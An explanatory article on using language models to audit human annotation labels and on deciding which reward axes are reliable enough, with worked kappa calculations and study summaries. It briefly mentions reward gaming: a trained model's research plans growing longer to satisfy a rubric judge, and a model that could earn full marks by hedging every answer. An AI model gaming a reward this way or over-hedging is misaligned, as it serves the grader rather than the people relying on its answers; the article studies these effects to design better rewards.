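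Researchers also use "audit" for the reverse practice, in which people check a model's labels. For example, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) used three language models to judge whether AI assistants had dismissed signs of a safety problem, and people then checked 100 of these judgements. Kappa was 0.71 to 0.81 between the models' majority verdict and each annotator, and 0.68 between the annotators. This agreement supports the models' labels if the human labels are taken as the standard. When the human labels are also in doubt, neither set can be the standard, so an audit needs a further judgement from experts.

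### How to run an audit

1. Give the model the annotators' instructions, items and answer options, but hide their labels. A model that sees a label may simply go along with it, and a model with different instructions may disagree only because of the wording.
2. Label each item several times and vary the order of the options. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Swapping the two changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Order mattered much less when Philippov and colleagues shuffled the dictionary senses that models chose from, which lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on average.
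3. Use models from more than one developer. Repeated runs of one model reveal where it is unsure, but they also repeat its settled mistakes.
4. Measure how well annotators agree with each other and how well the model agrees with individual annotators.
5. Ask experts to review the disputed labels and a random sample of the undisputed ones, without telling them which are which or who chose each label.

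Philippov and colleagues used much of this procedure to choose the 363 hard word-sense items that their lexicographers labelled. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and chose the items on which at least six variants gave an answer that differed from the original label. The lexicographers didn't know which sense was the original label. By majority vote, they changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The researchers removed the other 56 items because most of the lexicographers found no suitable answer or all three disagreed with each other. The lexicographers therefore confirmed about a quarter of the original labels, even though most variants had given a different answer for each one.

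### What experts miss if they review only disputed labels

Suppose a model disputes 1,500 of 10,000 labels, and experts find that 900 of those are wrong. Counting only these errors gives an error rate of 9%, which leaves out any mistakes the model didn't dispute. If experts also check 200 of the 8,500 undisputed labels and find eight mistakes, that suggests about 4% of the undisputed labels, or 340, are wrong, which raises the estimated error rate to 12.4%. Because the sample is small, the number of errors among the undisputed labels could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 650.

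If experts review only the labels that differ from the language model's, they will miss the mistakes that the model and the annotators have in common. Some of these mistakes may follow a pattern that would remain in the dataset and that a reward model would learn. The corrections would also bring the dataset closer to the model's labels, because experts would change labels only where the two differ.

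Philippov and colleagues compared the 4,554 labels they left unreviewed with the answers of five other model families. All five disputed the same 16 labels, and at least four disputed 51, or 1.1%. Few obvious mistakes probably remained, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes that all the models share with the annotators. The researchers did not have lexicographers review a random sample, which they acknowledge is the only way to get an error rate.

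In one example from their data, an audit based on the answers of three leading models would have missed such a mistake. The sentence mentioned a "180-page negotiation text". The original annotator and all three models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, but the three lexicographers unanimously chose a different sense, the activity of negotiating.

Even unanimous models can be wrong often enough to matter. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three models to judge whether mathematical proofs were correct, and kept only proofs on which five judgements were unanimous. People then checked samples from 30 batches, each with its own combination of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. Although every batch had passed the unanimity test, they rejected 12 because human and model verdicts matched too rarely. In the 18 accepted batches, the verdicts matched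 94.3% of the time on average.

### Four combinations of agreement

A developer has to compare the model's agreement with annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. Suppose each annotator mislabels 20% of responses at random on a balanced yes-or-no axis. Their kappa with each other is 0.36, so even a perfect model would have a kappa of only √0.36 = 0.60 with a single annotator. A model with a 5% error rate would reach 0.54 and fail a threshold of 0.6, although it is far more accurate than the annotators.

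The model also has to be compared with single annotators, just as the annotators are compared with each other. The majority vote of three such annotators is wrong only about 10% of the time, so the same model would reach a kappa of 0.71 with the majority. Comparing that figure with the annotators' 0.36 would exaggerate the model's advantage.

| Between annotators | Between annotators and model | Possible explanations | What to do next |
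|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The label is clear, or people and the model share a mistake | Have experts check a random sample |
| High | Low | The model lacks knowledge or context, or the annotators share a habit that the instructions don't mention | Have experts review disputed labels |
| Low | High, for such noisy labels | Annotators make random errors, or the model sides with a majority | Ask annotators to repeat some labels |
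| Low | Low | The instructions are unclear, people want different things, or the quality is hard to judge | Rewrite the instructions and compare groups of annotators |

For an axis that would fail a gate, the most promising result is that annotators agree little with each other but relatively well with the model. This suggests that the labels contain a signal and that buying more labels per response would reveal it. But the same pattern can arise when annotators have different preferences. In the earlier example, where one annotator in five prefers detailed answers, kappa between annotators is 0.29. A model that always prefers short answers would have a kappa of 0.54 with a randomly chosen annotator, the highest possible value. If the developer replaced the human labels with the model's, the minority's preference would disappear from the data.

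When both figures are low, the model adds little information. It may be failing for the same reason as the annotators or for a different one, such as being unable to open a cited source. A developer shouldn't drop an axis based on the model's disagreement alone.

### Relabelling SemCor

Training on the new labels is a stronger test of an audit than counting disagreements. Philippov and colleagues did this with SemCor, a collection of English text in which people had labelled the senses of 226,036 words. GPT-5.5 relabelled all of them for $866, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, for $155. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human label on 21.3% of the words and Gemma on 21.9%. Both disagreed most often on verbs, about 30% of the time.

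The researchers then retrained three older word-sense systems on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same. They tested the systems on a standard test set that people had labelled before GPT-5.5 and Gemma existed.

| System | Accuracy with SemCor's human labels | With GPT-5.5's labels | With Gemma's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 79.8% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
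| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

GPT-5.5's labels raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points and Gemma's by 2.0 to 2.5. On a version of the test set that another team had corrected by hand, GPT-5.5's labels raised accuracy by 5.3 to 6.2 points. The gains may be larger there because the retrained systems had lost points on the original test for correct answers.

The systems matched the human test labels more often, even though they had trained on labels that contradicted human annotators in a fifth of cases. If they had merely learned to imitate GPT-5.5, they should have matched its answers more often and the human test labels less often.

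SemCor's original labels had apparently taught the systems to choose the most common sense of a word too often. Its annotators had chosen the first sense in WordNet, usually the most common one, for 73.7% of words, while GPT-5.5 chose it for 68.1%. After retraining on GPT-5.5's labels, the systems improved by 11.7 to 17.6 points on test items where another sense was correct, but lost 0.5 to 3.3 points where the first sense was correct. The losses may have occurred because GPT-5.5 sometimes wrongly chose another sense.

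SemCor's true error rate could be lower or higher than 21%. Many of the disputed distinctions are very fine. In a sentence about restricting employee benefits to those paid for by profit-sharing, the original label for "restrict" was "place restrictions on" and GPT-5.5 chose "place limits on". Even professional lexicographers often disagree about senses this close. No experts reviewed the roughly 48,000 labels that GPT-5.5 disputed, and some of its changes were probably wrong. GPT-5.5 and the annotators may also have made the same mistakes on words where they agreed. The retraining shows that the new labels were better for training overall, but not which individual changes were right.

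A developer could run the same test on a reward by training one reward model on the original labels and another on the relabelled ones, then comparing the two on new human labels that the auditing model had not influenced. The new labels should come from annotators the developer trusts. If they came from people who favour long answers, the model whose training labels favoured long answers more would score better.

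The SemCor result may not hold for axes such as tone, where people want different things. A model that applied one interpretation consistently could produce labels that are easier to learn from but misrepresent many of the original annotators.

### Audits of preference data

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited a widely used preference dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. They had eight reward models with high scores on a public benchmark rank the two responses in each pair. On 7% of pairs, all eight gave the higher score to the response that the annotator had rejected. On another 19%, only one to three of them agreed with the annotator. Together, these two groups made up 39% of the pairs about harmlessness and 21% of the pairs about helpfulness.

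Some of the labels were plainly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the annotator preferred a response that advised talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed over one that suggested a dog bed and toys.

Yeh and colleagues also checked labels that the reward models had not disagreed with. They grouped pairs by how many of the eight reward models agreed with the original annotator, with four groups ranging from none to all. They then drew 40 pairs at random from each group and had three people relabel them. The new annotators agreed with the original label more often when more reward models had agreed with it. Where all the reward models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to simple mistakes.

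The new annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", which the reward models couldn't. They often chose "both are bad" for pairs about harmlessness. Much of the reward models' disagreement about harmlessness may therefore have come from having to choose between two poor responses. If so, switching the label wouldn't help.

The researchers then cleaned the data automatically and trained a Llama model on the result. GPT-4 judged its responses to be at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data in up to 77% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the SemCor result. The figure includes ties, and GPT-4 may favour the same kinds of responses as the reward models that guided the cleaning, so comparisons by people would have been a better test.

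In *SEAL*, a second audit of the same dataset, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on the dataset still preferred the rejected response in 26% of pairs. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and inferred from these labels which response it favoured. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the annotator both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times.

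Revel and colleagues conclude that the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. Pairs on which both models disagree with the human label are good candidates for expert review. But the audit can't show whether the annotators were careless or applied a standard that neither model had learned.

### Models agree with each other more than with experts

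Using several models protects an audit against one model's peculiarities, but not against mistakes all the models make. Philippov and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on the 307 disputed word-sense items for which at least two lexicographers had chosen the same sense.

| Average kappa | Fine senses | Broad senses |
|---|---|---|
| Between lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
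| Between lexicographers and models | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Between models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

A model agreed with a lexicographer about as well as two lexicographers agreed with each other on broad word senses, and slightly but significantly less well on fine ones. The models agreed with each other much more than with the lexicographers at both levels.

High agreement between models would be reassuring if it came only from accuracy. Normalised cross-kappa, which Wong and colleagues used to compare annotators in different cities, provides a rough test of this. It would be close to 1 if models and experts differed only through random errors. It is 0.94 for broad senses but 0.80 for fine ones, so on fine senses the models share some readings that the experts don't.

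Language models can make the same mistakes, so when three of them reject a human label, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments. An audit that automatically replaced labels whenever all the models agreed would put their shared mistakes into the training data. Discussion between models or clearer rules may not help, since Han and Kim found that models can agree more with each other without agreeing more with experts.

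Language models and annotators may share a preference for long answers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a copy of the original model as the grader. In early experiments, the plans grew much longer. The researchers attributed this to longer plans having more chances to satisfy the rubric and to language-model judges tending to prefer long answers. They then imposed a strict length limit. If annotators also prefer long answers, an audit by a judge with the same preference would confirm their labels with high agreement.

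A developer can check whether annotators and the model share a bias toward longer responses by looking at pairs where experts judge the shorter response to be better. Both should choose the shorter response most of the time. If both usually choose the longer one, their agreement is weak evidence of quality.

### When the model is worse than the annotators

An audit depends on the model being good at the task. The TASTE benchmark measured how good models are at a kind of judgement that even specialists find difficult. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then built the benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about the judgement.

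In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Most other leading models were close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would match the label 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models is unreliable. The gap between the best model and the researchers is still fairly clear.

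The human figure also needs care. For many of the pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores that could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The pairs are also unusually clear cases. Before discussion and without selection for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of choices between proposals written for the same question. Discussion and selection for strong confidence raised that to 68%.

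The models had difficulty partly because they followed the wrong cue. They and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Yet this seemed to drive the models' choice in 42% of comparisons between proposals for the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on such pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs. An auditor who saw only the disagreements might have blamed the researchers for them.

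A weak model also makes an audit inefficient. Suppose that 20% of an axis's yes-or-no labels are wrong and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators':

| Accuracy of the model | Labels it disputes | Disputed labels that are wrong | Wrong labels it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 95% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% | 60% |

If 20% of the labels are wrong, experts using a 95% accurate model could find nearly all the errors by reviewing less than a quarter of the labels. With a 60% accurate model, they would review almost half of the labels, and about three quarters of those would be correct. Choosing labels at random would be nearly as efficient. Before a large audit, a developer should therefore test the model on a few hundred items that experts have already labelled, separately for each axis.

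### Testing whether a model can stand in for an annotator

How good a model has to be depends on how good the annotators are. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn:

1. Set one annotator aside and keep the others' labels for comparison.
2. On each item, check whether the model or the absent annotator comes closer to the others.
3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the absent annotator overall, with a small allowance because a model is cheaper.
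4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

With three annotators, the model has to succeed against two of them. The test is fairer than requiring a fixed accuracy, because a human annotator wouldn't always match the others either. But it needs the same people to label every item, which large projects rarely arrange.

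*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from any annotators. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks a few human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's label. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. By default, the model passes if there is strong statistical evidence that the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. If alpha between people is 0.50, disagreement must stay below 0.55, so alpha must stay above 0.45. The allowance is smaller for larger panels, because replacing one label out of many has less effect.

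Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the dataset, so a developer can't assume a model that passes on one axis will pass on another. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

The researchers recommend the test only where agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that people's labels share too little signal for a model to preserve. This limit still allows the test on many axes that would fail a threshold of 0.6.

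A pass means that the model reproduces the annotators' common judgement about as well as a typical annotator does, not that this judgement is correct. A model that shared the annotators' preference for long answers would pass easily and might even raise alpha. A model could also pass while failing to reflect a minority's judgements, which is why Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when the labels should represent all of them.

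Passing the test also doesn't justify replacing every annotator, because the test replaces only one label per item and keeps the rest human. Five people make partly different mistakes, so averaging their labels removes many of those mistakes. Averaging five runs of one model, or even of several models that agree as closely as those in the word-sense study, would remove far fewer.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

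A developer often needs a figure for a whole dataset, such as the share of rude responses or of wrong labels. Prediction-powered inference estimates it by labelling everything with a model and using a small human sample to correct the model's bias:

estimate = average model label on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the checked items

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 responses as rude. People check a random 500 and mark 24% as rude, while the model marked 31% of the same 500. The model overstates rudeness by seven points on the sample, so the estimate for the whole dataset is 30% − 7% = 23%. If the model and the people disagreed on 9% of the sample, the estimate is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way, compared with 3.7 for the 500 human labels alone. Matching that precision with only human labels would take more than 1,000 of them.

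When people label a random sample, many of the items are ones that the model has already labelled correctly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends people the items whose human labels are hardest to predict, and updates the choice as new labels arrive. Every item still has some chance of being checked by a person. The method gives more weight to labels from items that were unlikely to be checked, so the selection doesn't distort the result.

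The same weighting could cut the expert checks in the earlier audit of 10,000 labels from 1,700 to 500. Instead of reviewing all 1,500 disputed labels, experts could check a random 300, each of which would stand for five. If 180 were wrong, that would imply 900 errors among the disputed labels. Each of the 200 undisputed labels they checked would stand for 42.5, so the eight errors there would again imply 340. The estimated error rate would still be 12.4%, though with a wider margin of error. Without the weights, 188 errors in 500 checks would suggest an error rate of 38%.

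On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, the method by Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels to narrow its estimate to a range ten percentage points wide. The best competing method needed about 1,100. With Gao and colleagues' method, the developer can also check the estimate as often as they like and stop when it is precise enough. Doing this with an ordinary confidence interval would make the interval unreliable.

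These guarantees hold even if the model is biased, because the human labels are used to correct for its bias. A poor model only makes the estimate less precise. But the methods treat the human labels in the sample as correct, so they can't fix a mistake that the people checking also make. They also estimate an average, such as the share of wrong labels on an axis, and don't identify which unchecked labels are wrong.

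## Deciding axis by axis what may enter the reward

In 2024 NVIDIA measured agreement on five axes and then built a reward from three of them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report kappa with quadratic weights at three stages of the work:

| Axis | First labels | After improvements | After a final filter | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.65 |
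| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0 |

Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on every axis, and the reward was the weighted sum of those scores. An agreement threshold of 0.6 would have excluded coherence. A threshold of 0.5 would also have excluded coherence but admitted verbosity, the opposite of what NVIDIA did.

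NVIDIA chose the weights that best separated chosen responses from rejected ones on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 tasks that each contain one such pair. Better separation is a direct reason to include an axis, which a kappa can't provide. But NVIDIA also evaluated its reward models on RewardBench, so a high score there is weak evidence that the weights would suit other tasks.

### Why coherence had a low kappa

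Most responses in HelpSteer2 were coherent. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. This narrow spread alone could explain the lower kappa for coherence.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the annotators' errors:

1. Quadratically weighted kappa is roughly the share of variance that reflects real differences between responses.
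2. If the published standard deviations describe the average of three annotators' scores, the variance from real differences is about 1.48 for helpfulness and 0.29 for coherence.
3. The variance from one annotator's errors is the real variance multiplied by (1 − κ) / κ. This gives 0.39 for both axes, or a typical error of about 0.6 points.

By this estimate, annotators scored coherence as precisely as helpfulness. The same calculation gives typical errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points for the other three axes. Much like a rare label, coherence had a low kappa because few responses differed from the rest.

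Coherence scores vary so little that they seldom decide which response wins. Multiplying each axis's weight by the standard deviation of its scores gives 1.02 for correctness, 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.29 for coherence. But an incoherent response could lose up to 1.8 points out of a possible 7.6. Coherence therefore worked mainly as a penalty for occasional failures, which a gate would have removed.

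Annotators agreed better on verbosity, but NVIDIA couldn't tell from their agreement whether to reward long answers or short ones. Verbosity correlated at only 0.06 with helpfulness. NVIDIA still trained the reward model to predict it, and Wang and colleagues argue that this helps the model distinguish length from quality. After reinforcement learning with the three-axis reward, responses to a set of test questions averaged 1,497 characters, down from 1,514. An axis can therefore help train a reward model even if it has zero weight in the reward.

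### Kappas that rise by selection

NVIDIA's kappas rose partly because of which labels it chose to keep. Three annotators scored each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. NVIDIA then kept the three scores that agreed most closely. On average, 3.41 people scored each response, so about one response in five needed two more annotators.

Keeping the three closest labels raises agreement even if annotators answer at random. If five people toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question, at least three of them always match. A developer who kept three matching labels for each item would report perfect agreement, and a kappa of 1 if both answers occurred across the items. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but agreement still rises.

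NVIDIA also made real improvements. It clarified the guidelines, for example on whether to consider earlier turns of a conversation when rating coherence. Its contractor had at least two people review every annotation and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Because these changes happened together, the rise in agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 doesn't show how much the labelling itself improved.

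In the last stage, NVIDIA removed about 10% of the samples because annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness. It rose by only 0.041 for coherence and about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness agreement rose because the filter removed disagreements about helpfulness, not because annotators became more careful.

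In total, NVIDIA excluded about half of all annotations. The final kappa of 0.791 covers only the labels it kept, so two new annotators would probably agree less on a new response. A developer who wants to know how well people can apply an axis should measure kappa on a fresh sample without discarding any labels.

The selected labels produced a good reward model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. The two datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so agreement may explain only part of the gain.

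### Removing criteria during training

A developer can also apply a gate to single rubric criteria while training is under way. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, developed a gate for rewards in which a language model judges each response against a rubric. They measure whether the judge repeats its own verdicts:

1. The model in training writes 16 responses to a prompt. The judge applies every criterion to every response five times.
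2. For each criterion, the method separates two sources of variance. If q is the probability that the judge passes a given response, the total variance of the verdicts is Var(q) + average of q(1 − q). The first term comes from differences between responses and the second from inconsistent verdicts on the same response.
3. The share of variance that comes from differences between responses is called φ. For yes-or-no verdicts, φ is also the kappa that a developer would expect between two runs of the judge.
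4. The reward uses the average of the five verdicts, which is more reliable than one verdict. Averaging n verdicts leaves the differences between responses unchanged and divides the noise by n. The reliability of the average is therefore:

 ρ = nφ / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

5. The method calculates the probability that ρ is at least 0.5, which would mean that real differences are at least as large as the remaining noise. It removes the criterion if this probability is below 0.55.

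The expression for ρ is the Spearman-Brown formula. With five verdicts, ρ reaches 0.5 when φ is 1/6, so the gate corresponds to a kappa threshold of only about 0.17 between single runs. This threshold can be so low because the gate tests the average of the five verdicts, which is what enters the reward.

The method uses a probability because 16 responses give only a rough estimate of φ. Before it sees any verdicts, it treats low values of φ as more likely than high ones, and the probability of passing is 0.48. The verdicts then raise or lower it. Four invented criteria show how this works:

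| Passes out of five | Probability that differences outweigh noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for eight responses, 0 for the other eight | Close to 1 | Keep |
| 4 for eight responses, 1 for the other eight | About 0.49 | Remove |
| 3 for eight responses, 2 for the other eight | Below 0.01 | Remove |
| 5 for all sixteen | Too little evidence to tell | Keep |

The second criterion is a close call. A direct estimate from the same counts would put the reliability of the average at 0.58, high enough to keep the criterion, but the estimate is too uncertain to pass the gate. The fourth criterion stays because the method removes a criterion only on evidence of unreliability. It gives every response the same credit, so it doesn't affect which ones training reinforces. The method also keeps any criterion with a weight of at least 8, whatever the verdicts, so that noise can't remove the most important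 requirements.

This gate runs separately on every prompt, rather than accepting or rejecting an axis once before training. It can remove a criterion while the model's responses are all alike and restore it once they differ.

### What the gate gained

Yin and colleagues compared several versions of the gate on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. These are its scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

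| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 46.2 |
| Gate with a cut-off of 0.40 | 46.7 |
| Gate with a cut-off of 0.55 | 49.7 |
| Gate with a cut-off of 0.70 | 44.6 |
| Gate based on a direct estimate of reliability | 48.7 |
| Random removal of as many criteria as the 0.55 gate | 43.1 |

Across five test sets, the 0.55 gate raised the average score by 3.1 points for this model and 3.7 points for one with 30 billion parameters. Removing inconsistent criteria helped, while removing criteria at random did harm, which supports the fourth premise of the argument for a gate, at least for noisy model judges. More than 40% of the criteria on HealthBench were unstable, so there was a lot of noise to remove.

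The benefit depended heavily on the cut-off. At 0.40 the gate removed 1.6% of HealthBench criteria and changed little. At 0.70 it removed 25.8%, and the model did worse than with no gate. A strict gate can therefore discard more useful information than noise. The researchers compared these cut-offs on their test questions, so the best one may look slightly better than it would on new questions.

The same judge model scored the responses in training and in these tests, so the test scores could reflect the judge's biases. Experts therefore compared the 4-billion-parameter models' responses without knowing which model had written them. On 100 medical questions, they preferred the model trained with the gate 72 times and the other model 9 times, with 19 ties. On 100 questions about law and finance, they preferred the gated model 79 times and the other model 18 times. These blind comparisons are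 stronger evidence than the judge's scores that the gate improved the answers.

Repeating the verdicts added less than 3% to training time because the judge could produce them in parallel, but it still had to produce five times as many. Using seven verdicts per response instead of five changed the scores by at most about half a point.

### A consistent judge can still be wrong

The gate measures whether one judge is consistent with itself, not whether people agree, so a judge that consistently favors longer answers could pass. Yin and colleagues included a separate length penalty in their training reward.

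In another test, greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word instead of sampling, made a judge's verdicts steadier but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with a judge that sampled and reasoned at length. A developer who chose judges by repeatability alone would have picked the less accurate one.

Repeatability also varies between judges. When three models each graded the same 100 outputs four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same total score every time to 76% of them, Claude Opus 5 to 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash to 40%. A criterion could pass the test with one judge and fail it with another, so a developer who changes the judge has to run the test again.

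The blind comparisons of finished answers are easier to trust than the study's figures for the accuracy of the training signal. On questions about law and finance, the signal matched expert labels on 95.9% of items with the gate and 72.2% without it. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the experts could answer "drop" as well as "pass" or "fail" when they assessed the gated signal. Removing unreliable items also can't explain the whole gain, since the gate removed about 15% of the items, while wrong verdicts fell from 28% of items to 2%. Either the judge's verdicts or the experts' labels must have differed between the two comparisons on many of the remaining items.

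### When a disputed axis rarely decides

Disagreement about an axis matters less if it seldom changes which response wins. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, measured this for a reward that should favour legal answers supported by the documents a model was given. Four models answered 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, sometimes with the key passage missing. A fifth model then labelled the 2,400 answers on four axes.

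The researchers compared two responses one axis at a time instead of adding the axes together. If the documents contained the answer, they compared answer behaviour first and preferred an attempt to a refusal. If the responses tied, they compared faithfulness to the documents, then correctness, then completeness, and the first difference decided the preference. If the key passage was missing, they compared only answer behaviour and preferred a refusal.

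Three other models relabelled all the answers as a check:

| Axis | Raw agreement between four judges | Fleiss' kappa | Pairs that the axis decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer behaviour | 99.9% | 0.998 | 957 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 0.379 | 169 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 0.771 | 56 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 0.722 | 38 |

A kappa threshold of 0.6 would have removed faithfulness, one of the main qualities the reward was meant to teach. Its kappa is low partly because the labels are unbalanced, with 86% of the attempted answers counted as fully supported.

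Franzone and colleagues then rebuilt the preferences from the other judges' labels. Of the 1,220 pairs, 91.7% kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. The remaining 7% presumably became ties. A tie leaves slightly less training data, but it doesn't train the reward model toward the opposite preference.

The overall figure is less reassuring for the disputed axes. Answer behaviour decided more than three quarters of the pairs, and 99.8% of those stayed the same. About 164 of the other 263 pairs, or 62%, were unchanged. A developer who uses this test should therefore report results separately for each axis. The four judges were also all language models, which may make the same mistakes.

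Agreement on answer behaviour was nearly perfect, with a kappa of 0.998, but this didn't reveal a length imbalance that made the labels hard to learn from. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while answers averaged about 100, so length differed sharply in most training pairs. Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model only from 59.3% to 60.7%. After the researchers balanced the lengths, it reached 81.8%.

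### Retiring an axis or keeping it for diagnosis

Some axes have so little agreement that a developer may want to stop using them. In *DramaChain Bench*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) retired three of 66 axes from a benchmark of AI-made short dramas. Three professional annotators scored each item, and the researchers correlated each person's score with the average of the other two. This correlation was close to zero for the retired axes, one of which concerned how much movement a video contained.

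The researchers argue that low agreement between people is a better reason to retire an axis than poor performance by an automated scorer. If people can't reproduce their judgements, a scorer has nothing reliable to match, but if people agree and the scorer doesn't, the scorer needs to improve. For example, on whether sound matched the picture, the human correlation was 0.448 and the scorer's was 0.075. Retiring that axis because of the scorer would have excluded from the reward a problem that viewers can plainly perceive.

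Shi and colleagues retired some axes with correlations near zero but kept one about whether a storyboard avoided unnecessary additions (−0.023) and one about audiovisual style (0.041). They recommend repairing the first criterion because the difficulty lies in applying it. This seems a better first step than retirement, though it makes their rule for retiring axes less clear. Low variation in scores could also partly explain the low correlations, as it did for coherence in HelpSteer2. The average human score for audiovisual style was 4.11 out of 5.

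When they trained their own judge models, they gave less weight to individual labels with high disagreement, or left those labels out, rather than removing a whole axis. On single images, the trained judge's average scores for the image generators correlated with human averages at 0.955, compared with 0.937 for a judge that worked from instructions. The trained judge had learned from many human scores, so the treatment of disputed labels may have contributed little to the gain.

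An axis can also remain in the data without affecting the score. *HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) presents a detector for false or unsupported answers from diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole text. Two annotators agreed on the main label, whether an answer was correct, for 113 of 120 answers, which would be a kappa of about 0.88 if correct and incorrect answers were equally common. They agreed less on the type of error, such as a fabrication or an incomplete answer.

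Zhao and colleagues therefore based the detector's score on the yes-or-no decision and kept the types only for diagnosis. The separation wasn't complete, because the detector also learned to output the type, so errors in those labels could still have influenced it. HIVE is a detector, but a developer could divide the labels for a reinforcement learning reward in the same way. The reward could depend on whether a response contains a factual error, and engineers could use the less reliable types to see what kinds of error remain.

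### A worked decision

Suppose a developer wants to reward responses that express the right amount of confidence. Ana and Ben label the same 400 responses:

| | Ben: overconfident | Ben: about right | Ben: overcautious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: overconfident | 45 | 30 | 5 | 80 |
| Ana: about right | 30 | 165 | 45 | 240 |
| Ana: overcautious | 5 | 45 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 240 | 80 | 400 |

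The labels match on 60% of the responses. Chance agreement is 44%, so kappa is 0.29, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.37. Sampling error therefore can't explain why kappa is below 0.6 on this axis.

Label frequencies don't explain it either. Each annotator uses "overcautious" for 20% of responses, and at that frequency two people who each mislabeled 5% of responses would have a kappa of about 0.73. Ana also uses each label as often as Ben does, so neither is stricter overall.

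The developer next calculates kappa for each end of the scale separately, and the number of labels that would make the average reliable enough to judge individual responses. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of labels n needed to raise a single-label reliability r to a target R:

n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

| Distinction | Kappa | 95% interval | Labels per response for a reliability of 0.7 |
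|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident or not | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.57 | 3 |
| Overcautious or not | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.35 | 9 |

For "overcautious", the formula gives 0.7 × 0.78 / (0.22 × 0.3) = 8.3 annotators. Eight annotators would reach a reliability of 0.69, and nine 0.72. Because the kappa is uncertain, the true requirement could be from 5 to 24 annotators.

If the developer merged "overcautious" with "about right" to keep only the more reliable distinction, the reward would penalise overconfidence but not excessive caution. A model could then earn full marks by hedging every answer. In this case, merging the labels would do more harm than rejecting the whole axis.

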